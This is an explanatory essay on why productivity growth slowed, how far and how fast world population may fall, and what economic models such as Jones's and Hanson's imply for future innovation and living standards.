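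In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested whether uncounted digital benefits could explain the slowdown. He estimated that the drop in productivity growth after 2004 was costing the United States close to $3 trillion of output a year by 2015. If digital benefits made up the gap, countries that make or use more information technology should show larger slowdowns, but they don't. Published estimates of the value people get from the internet also fell far short of the missing output. The industries that produce digital goods and services are so small that their true growth would have to be several times the official figure to explain even a modest share of the gap.

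In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the statistics as well as they could, particularly the prices of computers and software. The corrections raised growth both in 1995–2004 and afterwards, but more in the earlier period, when America made more of its own computer hardware, so the slowdown in labour productivity became slightly larger. They accept that free search engines and social networks make people better off, but mostly in their leisure time, which measures of market productivity have never covered.

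Later work has found large measurement errors, but they don't explain the slowdown. When a new producer's better product drives an old one off the market, statisticians often assume that the quality-adjusted price changed in line with the prices of surviving products, so they miss some of the improvement. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019) that this hid about half a percentage point of American growth a year from 1983 to 2013, and that the hidden amount rose only slightly towards the end. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up Facebook, and concluded that counting its benefits would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth, a small fraction of the drop of about 1.5 points that Syverson was trying to explain.

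### Why growth slowed

Robert Gordon, who co-wrote the transatlantic comparison, gives the best-known explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, American homes acquired running water, sewers, electric light and telephones, and travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet. Each of these changes could happen only once. Airliners fly no faster today than in 1958. Gordon argues that computers have transformed entertainment and communication but left most of daily life largely unchanged.

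This fits the timing of the mid-century boom well. It is weaker as a prediction, because although indoor plumbing can be invented only once, future inventions may matter as much. Gordon forecast in 2016 that output per hour would grow by about 1.2 percent a year until 2040. In the business sector, it has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 2019. Growth there normally runs a few tenths of a point above growth in the whole economy, but even allowing for that, his forecast looks low so far.

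Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) makes a related argument about easy gains, which he calls low-hanging fruit. They include free land and clever children who had previously gone uneducated, as well as the great inventions. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 6 percent in 1900 to about three quarters in 1970, a gain the country could not repeat. Cowen expected growth to recover when some new technology created another set of easy gains.

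Thiel blames institutions for the slowdown, citing regulation and risk aversion. This is plausible for nuclear power and housing, where permits are slow and costly. Many rich countries also tightened environmental and safety rules at around the same time, which could explain why the slowdown was international. His explanation accounts less well for why growth revived in the mid-1990s and faded ten years later, since the rules did not loosen and tighten at those times.

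Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that most of the recent slowdown results from success. American GDP per person grew by 2.25 percent a year from 1950 to 2000 and by about 1 percent from 2000 to 2016, a drop of 1.25 percentage points. He assigns about 0.8 points to slower growth in human capital, the amount of work and skill available per person. Families had fewer children as women gained better opportunities and control over births, so the population aged and a smaller share of it worked. Schooling also levelled off. The shift from goods to services accounts for another 0.2 points. Most of the remaining quarter of a point comes from workers moving less often between firms and regions. Vollrath finds little role for taxes or regulation.

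The shift to services lowers growth even if productivity keeps growing at the same rate within each industry. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in factories and 1 percent in services such as teaching and nursing. When each makes up half the economy, the average is 2 percent. As factories become more productive, people can buy all the goods they want with less of their income, and they spend the rest on services. Once services reach 70 percent of the economy, the average falls to 1.6 percent.

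Vollrath's accounting depends on where he divides the century. His first period averages the boom before 1973 with the slump after it, so he explains why income growth fell after 2000 but not the larger drop in total factor productivity growth after 1973. Ageing can't explain that earlier drop, because the workforce was then growing faster than the population. Gordon and Cowen explain the 1970s better than Vollrath does, though his account of the years since 2000 is better than theirs.

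### Which of these causes could AI remove?

If Gordon or Cowen is right, AI that can do research is a natural remedy. It might find the next great inventions sooner, and it would add a large pool of untapped talent, as educating more children did in Cowen's account. It would help less if few inventions as valuable as electricity remain to be found.

AI does not by itself remove planning rules. Andreessen made a similar point at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, warning that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). He separates fast sectors such as consumer electronics from slow ones such as health care, education and housing, where government policy holds back new technology. He expects that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects. The Cato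 Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* uses this remark to argue that most of the barriers are for legislatures and licensing boards to remove. A pause in AI development would reduce growth only slightly in sectors where the rules would have kept the technology out anyway.

On Vollrath's account, AI could offset the slowdown without reversing its causes. Software that teaches or diagnoses well would raise productivity within services, and automation could make up for a smaller workforce, though existing machines can already ease much of that labour problem. AI would not bring back large families, and by making goods even cheaper it could shift more spending towards the services that people want from other people. Part of the slowdown may not need a remedy, since it comes from people choosing smaller families and being able to afford more care and schooling.

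## How far and how fast will the world's population fall?

The United Nations (UN) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow* (2024). These projections date from 2024. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, expected a new edition in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026), but in September the UN still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

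The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak before 2100 at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In its low scenario, where women have on average about half a child fewer than in the central one, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, roughly its size in 2011. That is only 15 percent fewer people than today, so a fall to a small fraction of the present population would come in the 22nd century or later, if at all.

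### What separates the forecasts

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the low scenario is about right. He told the journalist Derek Thompson that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023 and that the population will start to shrink in 2055 (Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*). Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University have since put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

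Two research institutes have published forecasts that fall between his and the UN's, or close to the UN's. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle published its forecast in 2020, which Inverse summarised. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria described its newest projections in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026).

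| Forecast | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, central scenario | 10.3 billion, 2080s | 10.2 billion |
| IIASA, central scenario | just over 10 billion, around 2080 | about 10 billion |
| IHME | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion, around 2056 | – |
| UN, low scenario | 8.9 billion, 2053 | 7.0 billion |

The forecasters differ only slightly over today's birth rate. Deseret News (2024) gives the UN's estimate of world fertility as 2.25 children per woman and Fernández-Villaverde's as 2.18. The replacement rate for the whole world is about 2.2, rather than the 2.1 usual in rich countries, because more girls in poor countries die before they can have children. The UN's estimate is therefore just above replacement and Fernández-Villaverde's is just below, and patchy birth records in parts of Africa make it hard to tell which is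 right. Fernández-Villaverde allows that fertility may have fallen below replacement in 2022 or 2024.

The forecasts diverge because they assume different fertility rates. The UN expects world fertility to fall to about 1.84 births per woman by 2100, while IHME expects it to reach 1.8 by 2050 and 1.6 by 2100. When IHME released its 2020 forecast, its director, Christopher Murray, said the UN assumed that fertility in low-fertility countries would climb back to about 1.8. He expected it to settle below 1.5 among educated women with access to contraception (Taipei Times, 2020). Fernández-Villaverde expects world fertility to keep falling for another 20 to 30 years.

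He attributes the UN's higher numbers partly to institutional pride, since the UN spent decades warning of a population explosion. Pride can't be the whole explanation, because IIASA's projections are close to the UN's and the US Census Bureau's are higher. The Bureau projects 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to RZN.info's *Пожилые впервые численно превзошли детей младше пяти лет* (2026), while the UN projects 10.0 billion.

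### Why numbers keep rising after births fall

Population starts to fall later than fertility because of the age structure, a lag demographers call population momentum. The number of births depends on how many women are of childbearing age, which reflects birth rates 20 to 40 years earlier, while most deaths occur in older, smaller generations.

A population can keep growing for a generation after fertility falls below replacement. Suppose a population of 230 has 50 grandparents, 80 parents and 100 children. The children grow up and have 1.5 children per woman, below the replacement rate of 2.1, so they produce 71. By then the original grandparents have died, leaving 80 + 100 + 71 = 251 people, 9 percent more than before. In the next generation, 80 people die and 51 are born, so the population shrinks to 222.

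Momentum also slows any recovery. If those 51 children go back to having 2.1 each, the population still falls to 173 and then 153, because there are so few of them to become parents. In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (2026), the economist Kevin Kuruc describes a simulation in which fertility in every country below replacement returns to replacement at once and stays there. World population in 2100 is only 17 percent larger than it would otherwise be. He also notes that about 75 percent of the Americans who will be alive in 2050 have already been born. They include nearly everyone who could be doing research by then, so no change in birth rates can much affect the number of potential researchers before mid-century.

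### How quickly a population halves

Hanson's estimate of the innovation left before a pause, described earlier, uses a simple approximation for the speed of decline. He takes a generation to be 30 years and ignores migration and changes in lifespan. Each generation is then F/2.1 times as large as the one before, where F is the number of children per woman, and

years to halve = 30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1/F)

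If women have an average of 1.48 children, each generation is about 70 percent as large as the last. After two generations, or roughly 60 years, the population is about half its original size (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49).

| Children per woman | Size of next generation | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 84% | about 120 |
| 1.57 | 75% | 71 |
| 1.48 | 70% | 60 |
| 1.05 | 50% | 30 |
| 0.80 | 38% | 22 |

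Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that a fertility rate of 1.68 children per woman halves the population in 120 years, but that is correct only if the replacement rate is exactly 2.0. His other figures imply a replacement rate of 2.1, in which case the population halves in about 93 years.

The formula describes a population whose momentum has run out, so it exaggerates how quickly the world would shrink. In IIASA's central scenario, fertility converges on 1.75, and the formula would put the population in 2300 at 30 percent of its size in 2100. IIASA projects 42 percent, or 4.2 billion people, partly because the populations of countries with 28 percent of the world's people in 2100 will not yet have peaked.

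### Which countries shrink first

The table combines UN projections with recent birth rates, mostly from Thompson, Aris and IHME. EcoWatch reports the projection for India, and the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports the one for Africa.

| Place | Children per woman | Population now | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | about 0.8 | 52 million | more than halves by 2100 |
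| China | just under 1 | 1.40 billion | 633 million in 2100 |
| India | just under 2 | 1.46 billion | 1.7 billion in the 2060s, then down 12% by 2100 |
| United States | 1.57 | 347 million | no peak before 2100 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 4 (2021) | about 1.3 billion | Africa's share of the world rises from 19% to 26% by 2050 |

China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, and the IMF article puts the loss over the next 25 years at 156 million. South Korea's birth rate has risen for two years but remains among the lowest in the world. The UN projects that the United States will keep growing, but only because it assumes continued immigration. Without immigration, the country would have about 130 million fewer people in 2100, according to Ajker Patrika's *পৃথিবীর জনসংখ্যা কি এবার কমতে শুরু করবে*. The Census Bureau, by contrast, expects an eventual decline, according to Newsroom America's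 *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026).

Total population is a poor guide to how many people could do research. A fall in births reduces the number of people entering working age within 15 to 20 years, but the total still includes the large older generations until they die. China's working-age population peaked in the mid-2010s, several years before its total population did. Projections show the working-age population falling from about 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100, a drop of 70 percent, compared with 55 percent for the total population.

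The world as a whole is also ageing, but more slowly. The Census Bureau expects the number of people over 65 to rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion in 2060, which would account for more than half of population growth over that period. Many of the additional workers will be African. In 2020, IHME forecast that Nigeria's labour force would grow from 86 million to more than 450 million by 2100, while China's would shrink. The supply of researchers will therefore depend heavily on whether countries that now train few scientists begin to train many.

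### How far to trust the projections

Recent UN projections have mostly been too high. The 2019 edition projected that the world would have 10.9 billion people in 2100 and still be growing. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition lowered it to just under 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Voronoi. UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that 37 countries together recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected.

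That record doesn't show that the UN's low scenario is right. In 2025 China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people, about 40 percent of the way from the UN's central projection of 6.2 to its low one of 4.7. Wood Mackenzie expects the next revision to be less extreme than the low scenario. A run of errors in one direction can also end abruptly, as it did for demographers in the 1930s, who forecast decline shortly before a baby boom.

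Projections of the adult population to about 2050 are fairly reliable, because nearly all of those adults have already been born. After that, projections depend more and more on the choices of people not yet born. In IIASA's four scenarios, the largest population in 2100 is 1.6 times the smallest. By 2300 it is 16 times the smallest, and the scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

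### Has any country recovered?

The answer depends on how births are counted. The total fertility rate is a period rate, which combines one year's births to women of all ages. A cohort rate counts the children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. If women start having children at 30 instead of 25, the period rate dips during the change and then recovers, even if each woman still has the same number of children.

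Period fertility rates have returned to replacement in a few places. The American rate was back at about 2.1 in 2007 after more than thirty years below replacement, but it soon fell again. Kazakhstan's rate dropped to about 1.8 in the late 1990s and later rose above 3, though it had been below replacement for less than a decade. But in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) found that cohort rates, which measure how many children women have over their lives, have not rebounded where they have fallen low. They add that pronatal policies can change period rates a good deal without much changing cohort rates.

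Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reach a similar view from period rates. They split the fertility of 236 countries since 1950 into a movement common to all and a separate trend for each. Of the national trends, 219 are negative, with "not one leveling off" (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They also argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. Their best guess is a small rebound as postponed births arrive, with East Asia staying near 1, Latin America around 1.2 and northern Europe perhaps near 1.5 (passages reproduced in Sawyer, *New Paper*, 2026).

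None of this proves that fertility will stay low for centuries. Women have had reliable contraception for only two or three generations, and we can't tell from past trends where a falling rate will stop. But the evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a recovery, and the timing of a recovery matters as much as whether it happens. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, show that the size of the world's eventual stable population depends on when fertility starts to return towards replacement. If the population halves every 60 years, each decade of delay makes the final population about 11 percent smaller. They calculate that if fertility never recovers, four-fifths of all the births there will ever be have already happened.

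### Could high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

Some groups still have large families, and their children often do the same. If that continues, these groups will make up a growing share of the world's population, which will eventually start to rise again. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson predicting that people with an inherited inclination to have many children would eventually multiply until incomes fell to subsistence. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects the population to shrink for several centuries and then recover through insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. He does not think this would sustain innovation in the meantime, since he expects such groups to discard many of today's values and technologies.

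Even on generous assumptions, a high-fertility group would take a long time to reverse the decline. Suppose one person in 1,000, in a world of 10 billion, belongs to a group whose women have four children each, and nobody ever leaves it. Women outside the group have 1.48 children each. By Hanson's approximation, the world's population falls for about 190 years before bottoming out near 1.7 billion, when the group makes up a third of humanity.

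But some people leave. With four children per woman, the group grows only if more than 52 percent of its children stay and raise families of the same size. If its fertility drops to 2.5, more than 84 percent have to. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, argue that even if people from large families tend to have large families themselves, this does not guarantee growth, because fertility can fall among high-fertility people too. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries and found that the average number of children women had by age 30 fell from earlier to later cohorts in all but two. Whole countries are not closed religious communities, so the Amish may be an exception, but they would have to keep their birth rate high and enough of their children in the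 community for many generations while the world around them changed.

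## What would a falling population do to the supply of new ideas?

In Jones's Empty Planet result, named after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, income per person rises towards a ceiling as the population shrinks. The ceiling depends on how fast the population falls and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation giving the growth of knowledge from research input and the stock of existing knowledge. Jones uses this one:

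growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge.
- N is the number of people. In the model everyone works and has ideas at the same time, so there is no separate count of researchers.
- α measures how much knowledge a given number of people produce. It is higher if more of them do research or if they do it better.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice the growth. If λ is 3/4, they produce only about 1.7 times as much.
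- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, a doubling of knowledge cuts the growth that the same people can produce to an eighth.

Bloom and colleagues' evidence on research productivity fits a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4.

Suppose first that the population grows at a steady rate n. Knowledge can grow steadily only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β, so that population growth exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Knowledge must then grow at a rate of λn/β. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, meaning that steady growth needs a steadily growing research input. With β at 3 and λ at 1, population growth of 1 percent a year sustains knowledge growth of only a third of a percent. Rich countries have grown faster than that, which Jones attributes to temporary sources such as rising education and better use of talent.

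If the population is constant, growth keeps slowing but never stops, and income eventually passes any given level. This doesn't hold if the population shrinks.

### Deriving the ceiling

Let the population fall at rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt), where N₀ is its size at the start and t is time in years. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β gives

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = α N₀^λ e^(−ληt)

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β changes, so adding up both sides over time gives the path of knowledge. Income per person in the model is A^σ. Nobody can count ideas directly, so Jones sets σ to 1, which makes income proportional to A. If y₀ is income at the start and g its initial growth rate, then

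y = y₀ [1 + (βg/λη)(1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ληt) shrinks to nothing and income approaches

y* = y₀ [1 + βg/λη]^(1/β)

The ceiling exists because the amount of research still to come is finite. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, the future will contain a total of 100 person-years for each person alive today. With λ at 1, that amounts to as much research as today's population would do in a century.

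In older models that go back to the economist Paul Romer, ideas do not get harder to find (β is 0), so a constant population produces constant percentage growth for ever. A shrinking population still hits a ceiling, but a much higher one than when ideas do get harder to find. If λ is 1, the ceiling is y₀e^(g/η).

Jones considers an example in which TFP initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population falls by 1 percent a year. Income levels off at 60 to 90 percent above its starting level if ideas get harder to find, and at about 2.7 times its starting level if they don't. He reports that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling in the first case and around 250 years in the second. These times don't match the income levels above, because his formula gives those times only if the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, the rate he uses later in the paper.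 The table applies his formulas to both rates.

| How ideas behave | Ceiling, 1% decline | Years to halfway | Ceiling, 0.5% decline | Years to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to find (β = 3, λ = 1) | 1.6 times | 49 | 1.9 times | 85 |
| Harder to find (β = 2, λ = 3/4) | 1.9 times | 73 | 2.5 times | 133 |
| No harder to find (β = 0, λ = 1) | 2.7 times | 97 | 7.4 times | 250 |

So if the population fell by 1 percent a year, growth would fade sooner than the published times suggest. But those times are measured from when the population starts falling at that rate, and in the UN's central scenario the world's population has barely begun to fall by 2100.

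The ceiling depends on the ratio of initial growth to population decline, so doubling the initial growth rate has the same effect as halving the rate of decline. In a 2020 draft, Jones assumed initial growth of 2 percent and a population decline of 1 percent, and got ceilings of 1.9 and 7.4 times the starting level.

Much of the slowdown would happen without any fall in population. In the first row of the table, income after a century is 83 percent higher if the population grows by 1 percent a year, 59 percent higher if it stays constant and 43 percent higher if it falls by 1 percent a year. After a century of decline, people are therefore about 10 percent poorer than they would have been with a constant population. The gap widens later because income keeps rising in the constant population but stops rising in the shrinking one.

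### Could income fall?

Income per person never declines in Jones's model. In Gilson's *Baby Bust* (2022), an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones distinguishes his result from Elon Musk's warnings of population collapse and says the slowdown is "not right around the corner".

If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, however, a shrinking population would eventually discover less than it lost, and living standards would fall. Jones leaves this out of his equations, though he notes that some declining civilizations did lose fundamental ideas. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where technology regressed over thousands of years, and on nearby Flinders Island, whose small population died out. Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole. Tiny, isolated groups without writing are poor evidence about a world of several billion people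 with libraries and computers, but these examples become more relevant if the population keeps declining for many centuries.

The model also leaves out inherited capital and natural resources such as land, either of which might make a smaller population richer. Fewer people would share the same buildings and machines, but Jones points out that capital per person can keep rising for this reason only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. He puts population decline at perhaps 1 percent a year or less, and depreciation at 3 to 5 percent or more. Land and other natural resources mostly don't wear out. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2023) model a larger population as having less land and fewer resources per person but making more discoveries. In their calibration, the discoveries more than make up for the scarcer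 resources in the long run, so a larger population ends up with higher income per person.

Newer theory mostly preserves the link between population and economic growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) combines population, capital and research in one model and finds that faster population growth raises long-run productivity growth under conventional assumptions but can lower it under others.

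### Can a society wait too long?

Jones then lets families choose how many children to have, instead of fixing the rate of population decline in advance. Parents value both consumption and descendants, and divide their time between work and raising children. They don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. In his calibration, the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year.

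Jones compares this with what an imaginary planner would choose if it maximised the welfare of a representative generation and did count those ideas. If the planner takes over early enough, population and income per person grow indefinitely, by 1.16 percent and 0.43 percent a year respectively. Jones calls this the Expanding Cosmos.

If the planner takes over late, the best choice changes because it depends on the ratio A^β/N^λ, which Jones loosely calls knowledge per person. This ratio rises as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks. The higher it is, the less an extra person's ideas add to existing knowledge, while the time needed to raise that person stays the same. Past a certain point, a lasting recovery is no longer worth the time it would take to raise more children, so the planner lets the population dwindle. In the calibration, this happens once TFP growth has dropped to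 about 0.1 percent a year.

Under Jones's equations, total factor productivity growth would take about 240 years to fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and by then the population would be about 30 percent of its original size.

In Jones's model, families could still have more children after the threshold, and the population would then grow again. The planner judges that the benefits no longer justify the effort, but a society that placed more value on future people could decide otherwise. The model therefore supports a weaker claim than Jones's statement in Gilson's interview that a policy to raise births "doesn't work" if it comes too late.

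The early recovery also requires people in the Expanding Cosmos to spend 46 percent of their time raising children, up from an eighth. If the benefit of extra consumption diminishes somewhat faster than in Jones's main calibration, the planner chooses a shrinking population from the outset. The possibility of a trap is therefore more believable than any particular estimate of when it would occur.

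### Hanson's innovation pause

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson ties innovation to the size of the world economy instead of the number of people. He argues that people try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but a richer world with better tools can pursue more innovations, which speeds it up. Growth has been roughly exponential outside a few rare jumps, so he infers that these two effects nearly cancel out. If the economy shrinks to half its peak size, the world makes at most half as many typical innovations a year as at the peak.

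To estimate how much innovation is left, he compares two economies of equal size in his Overcoming Bias post on the coming pause. One halves every H years for ever and the other doubles every D years. The shrinking economy produces a finite total over all future time, equal to H/ln 2 years of its initial output. The growing economy produces that much in T years, where

(D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) = H/ln 2

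and therefore

T = D·log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980 (D). A fertility rate of 1.48 halves the population every 60 years, and Hanson assumes that the economy shrinks at the same speed (H). The decline then yields T = D × log₂(1 + H/D), or about 43 years' worth of innovation. He expects about 30 years of growth before the decline begins, which brings the total left to roughly 73 years' worth. If the economy halves every 30 years instead, the total is 58, and if it halves every 120 years, it is 92.

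The formula converts all innovation during the decline into years of progress at the familiar pace, so these are not calendar years. Hanson's estimate is somewhat high because he assumes an abrupt switch from growth to decline, while a real economy would slow down before its peak. But he puts the population peak about thirty years earlier than the UN does, and using the UN's date raises the total to around 100 years' worth of progress.

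"Pause" overstates the early part of this decline. With a halving time of 60 years, innovation would still run at half its peak rate 60 years after the peak and at a quarter after 120 years.

### How different are the two models?

Jones's and Hanson's results are closer than they look. A ceiling of 1.6 times the starting income equals 46 years of growth at 1 percent, and 1.9 times equals 65 years. Hanson's figure for the period after the peak is 43 years. His formula follows from Jones's equation with λ set to 1, if research input rises and falls in step with world output. Jones's result is clearly more optimistic only if ideas do not get harder to find, in which case 100 years' worth of growth is still to come.

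Hanson's version is harsher because he also expects businesses to invest differently as markets shrink. In a growing world, they accept high fixed costs, such as a large factory, to make each unit cheaper. In a shrinking market, they would accept higher unit costs to keep fixed costs low. According to *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, they would also patch ageing systems at rising cost instead of replacing them. These losses would make the economy shrink faster than the population. Innovation would not recover its old pace until the economy had regained its old size, or later still if people had lost the habit of innovating. In Overcoming Bias's *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson estimates that this pause in innovation is about 40 years away.

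Hanson does not estimate how large the lost economies of scale would be. In Jones's model, output at first falls more slowly than population, because each person produces more as long as knowledge grows. Research that depended on output would then decline more slowly than research that depended on headcount. Hanson accepts that this could happen early in the decline but expects the lost economies of scale to outweigh this effect later.

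His focus on the economy does account for inventors' need for customers, which Jones's simple equation omits. Geruso and Spears argue that a shrinking population means smaller markets for innovation as well as fewer people contributing to it. A drug that would pay for its development in a world of 10 billion people may not in a world of 3 billion.

### Could more people do research?

Only a small share of people do research, and that share can change. American research input rose 23-fold between 1930 and 2015 while the population less than tripled. A society that wanted more ideas could move more people into research.

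Counting researchers separately doesn't remove the ceiling on income. Jones notes in the 2020 draft that a fixed split between researchers and other workers gives identical results, because a constant share of a shrinking population shrinks too. Raising the researchers' share tenfold overnight would lift the ceiling in the first row of the table, where the population falls by 1 percent a year, from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's income. If the same increase happened gradually, it could hold research input steady for 230 years at that rate of decline, and income would roughly double in that time.

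How much this matters depends on β. If ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), the same tenfold increase would raise the ceiling from 2.7 to about 22,000 times today's income, and the Empty Planet would not be a concern. With β at 3, the increase would delay stagnation and allow one further doubling of income.

Ekerdt and Wu's work suggests that the extra researchers would probably be less able on average than those already in the profession. The share of people working in research might not rise at all without deliberate policy. Jones cites a model by Sasaki and Hoshida in which people leave research as the population falls. But he also mentions that people may keep moving to cities, where they may be more inventive.

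Education might also compensate for falling numbers. *R&D-based Growth in the Post-modern Era* presents a model in which parents who have fewer children educate each of them more, and concludes that medium-run growth prospects are much better than conventional theory implies. Jones doubts that this can continue indefinitely. Sixteen years of schooling may bring every generation to the same high level of skill, but skill would keep growing only if those sixteen years taught each generation more than the last, and he knows of no data showing that they do. The two views are compatible, since better schooling can support growth for several generations even if skill eventually stops rising.

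### Could better institutions make up for fewer people?

Critics of both models can reply that good institutions matter more than population size. A smaller population with bold funders and quick regulators might discover more than a larger one without them, as Thiel's diagnosis of the slowdown roughly implies. This objection is strong over a few decades. A population that falls by 1 percent a year loses about a quarter of its people in thirty years, and reforms that made research 35 percent more effective would offset the loss.

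Hanson answers in the Overcoming Bias post that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success. That gives reason to doubt easy fixes, but it doesn't show that serious reform of science funding or drug approval would fail, since few countries have tried such reform.

Institutional reform has limits over longer periods. In Jones's equation, better institutions raise α, just as a larger share of researchers does. A one-time doubling of research effectiveness would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 1.9 times today's income, the same gain as from halving the rate of population decline. To keep income growing by 1 percent a year with β at 3, research would have to become 4 percent more effective every year, which means doubling every 17 years indefinitely. *Fertility as Metascience* compares institutional reform under these conditions to "making a dam more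 efficient when the river is running dry", but only one of those four percentage points offsets the falling population. The other three offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would slow growth even if births recovered to replacement. Machines that did research could supply some of the 4 percent annual improvement.

No one has been able to test the equation directly, because the world has never gone through a lasting population decline. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, quotes Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who write that births below replacement across the whole species have "never happened before in our history". Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors have to study individual countries instead, where a shrinking population can still use ideas from elsewhere.

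## Have countries with fewer births grown more slowly?

Since 1970, output per working-age adult has on average grown faster in countries with lower birth rates than in countries with higher ones, while total output has grown at about the same rate in both. The main evidence is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, July 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. Its results across countries weaken a good deal after controlling for other differences between them, and other economists find that ageing slows growth.

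### What the comparison found

Acemoglu and colleagues measure births per 100 people, a rate that fell worldwide from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. They relate each country's birth rate to its economic growth starting twenty years later, when those babies reach working age. They don't use population growth because income also affects it, since people move to prosperous places and live longer there. They compare countries with similar initial incomes and similar numbers of younger (20–45) and older (45–70) adults.

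A birth rate one percentage point lower is associated with output per working-age adult that is 22 log points higher after 40 years and 29 log points higher after 60. Log points are close to percentages only when changes are small, and these figures correspond to about 25 and 34 percent. *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary from the study authors' research centre at MIT, gives them as 22 and 29 percent.

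They also compared wages in 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work. They adjusted wages for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. The table shows the gain in log points associated with a birth rate one percentage point lower, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error is not statistically significant. The additional controls include education, urbanisation and region and, for commuting zones, the initial shares of manufacturing and farming.

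| Comparison | Growth period | Basic controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, output per working-age adult | 1970–2020 | 23 (11) | 4 (12) |
| Countries, two shorter periods | 1970–95, 1995–2020 | 22 (5) | 11 (6) |
| Commuting zones, wages | 1960–2020 | 15 (4) | 7 (2) |
| Commuting zones, two shorter periods | 1960–90, 1990–2020 | 11 (2) | 8 (1) |

The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the estimates shrink as controls are added. If education and region explain much of the link, then unmeasured differences, such as the quality of institutions, might explain the rest. The size of the basic estimate also calls for caution. The United States had a birth rate 1.6 points lower than Mexico's in 1950, and Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that this gap would account for 74 percent of the difference in growth between the two countries since 1970.

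The American results hold up better, but Smith doubts that birth rates explain them. Talented people moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, and industries that needed them followed. Those cities would have pulled ahead whatever their birth rates had been in 1940, and adjusting for college degrees captures only part of the difference in skill.

Growth can also reduce births. Goldin (2024), in *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, finds that the countries with the lowest fertility today grew very rapidly in the decades after the Second World War. She argues that such sudden change may have driven births down by causing conflicts between generations and between men and women. The twenty-year gap between births and growth partly guards against mistaking this effect for an effect of births on growth. Acemoglu and colleagues also find no difference in growth before the smaller generation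 reaches working age, as one would expect if births were the cause.

The finding on total output is imprecise. The central estimate for 1970–2020 is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is 13 log points, so the data are compatible with total output anywhere from about 22 percent lower to 30 percent higher when the birth rate is a point lower.

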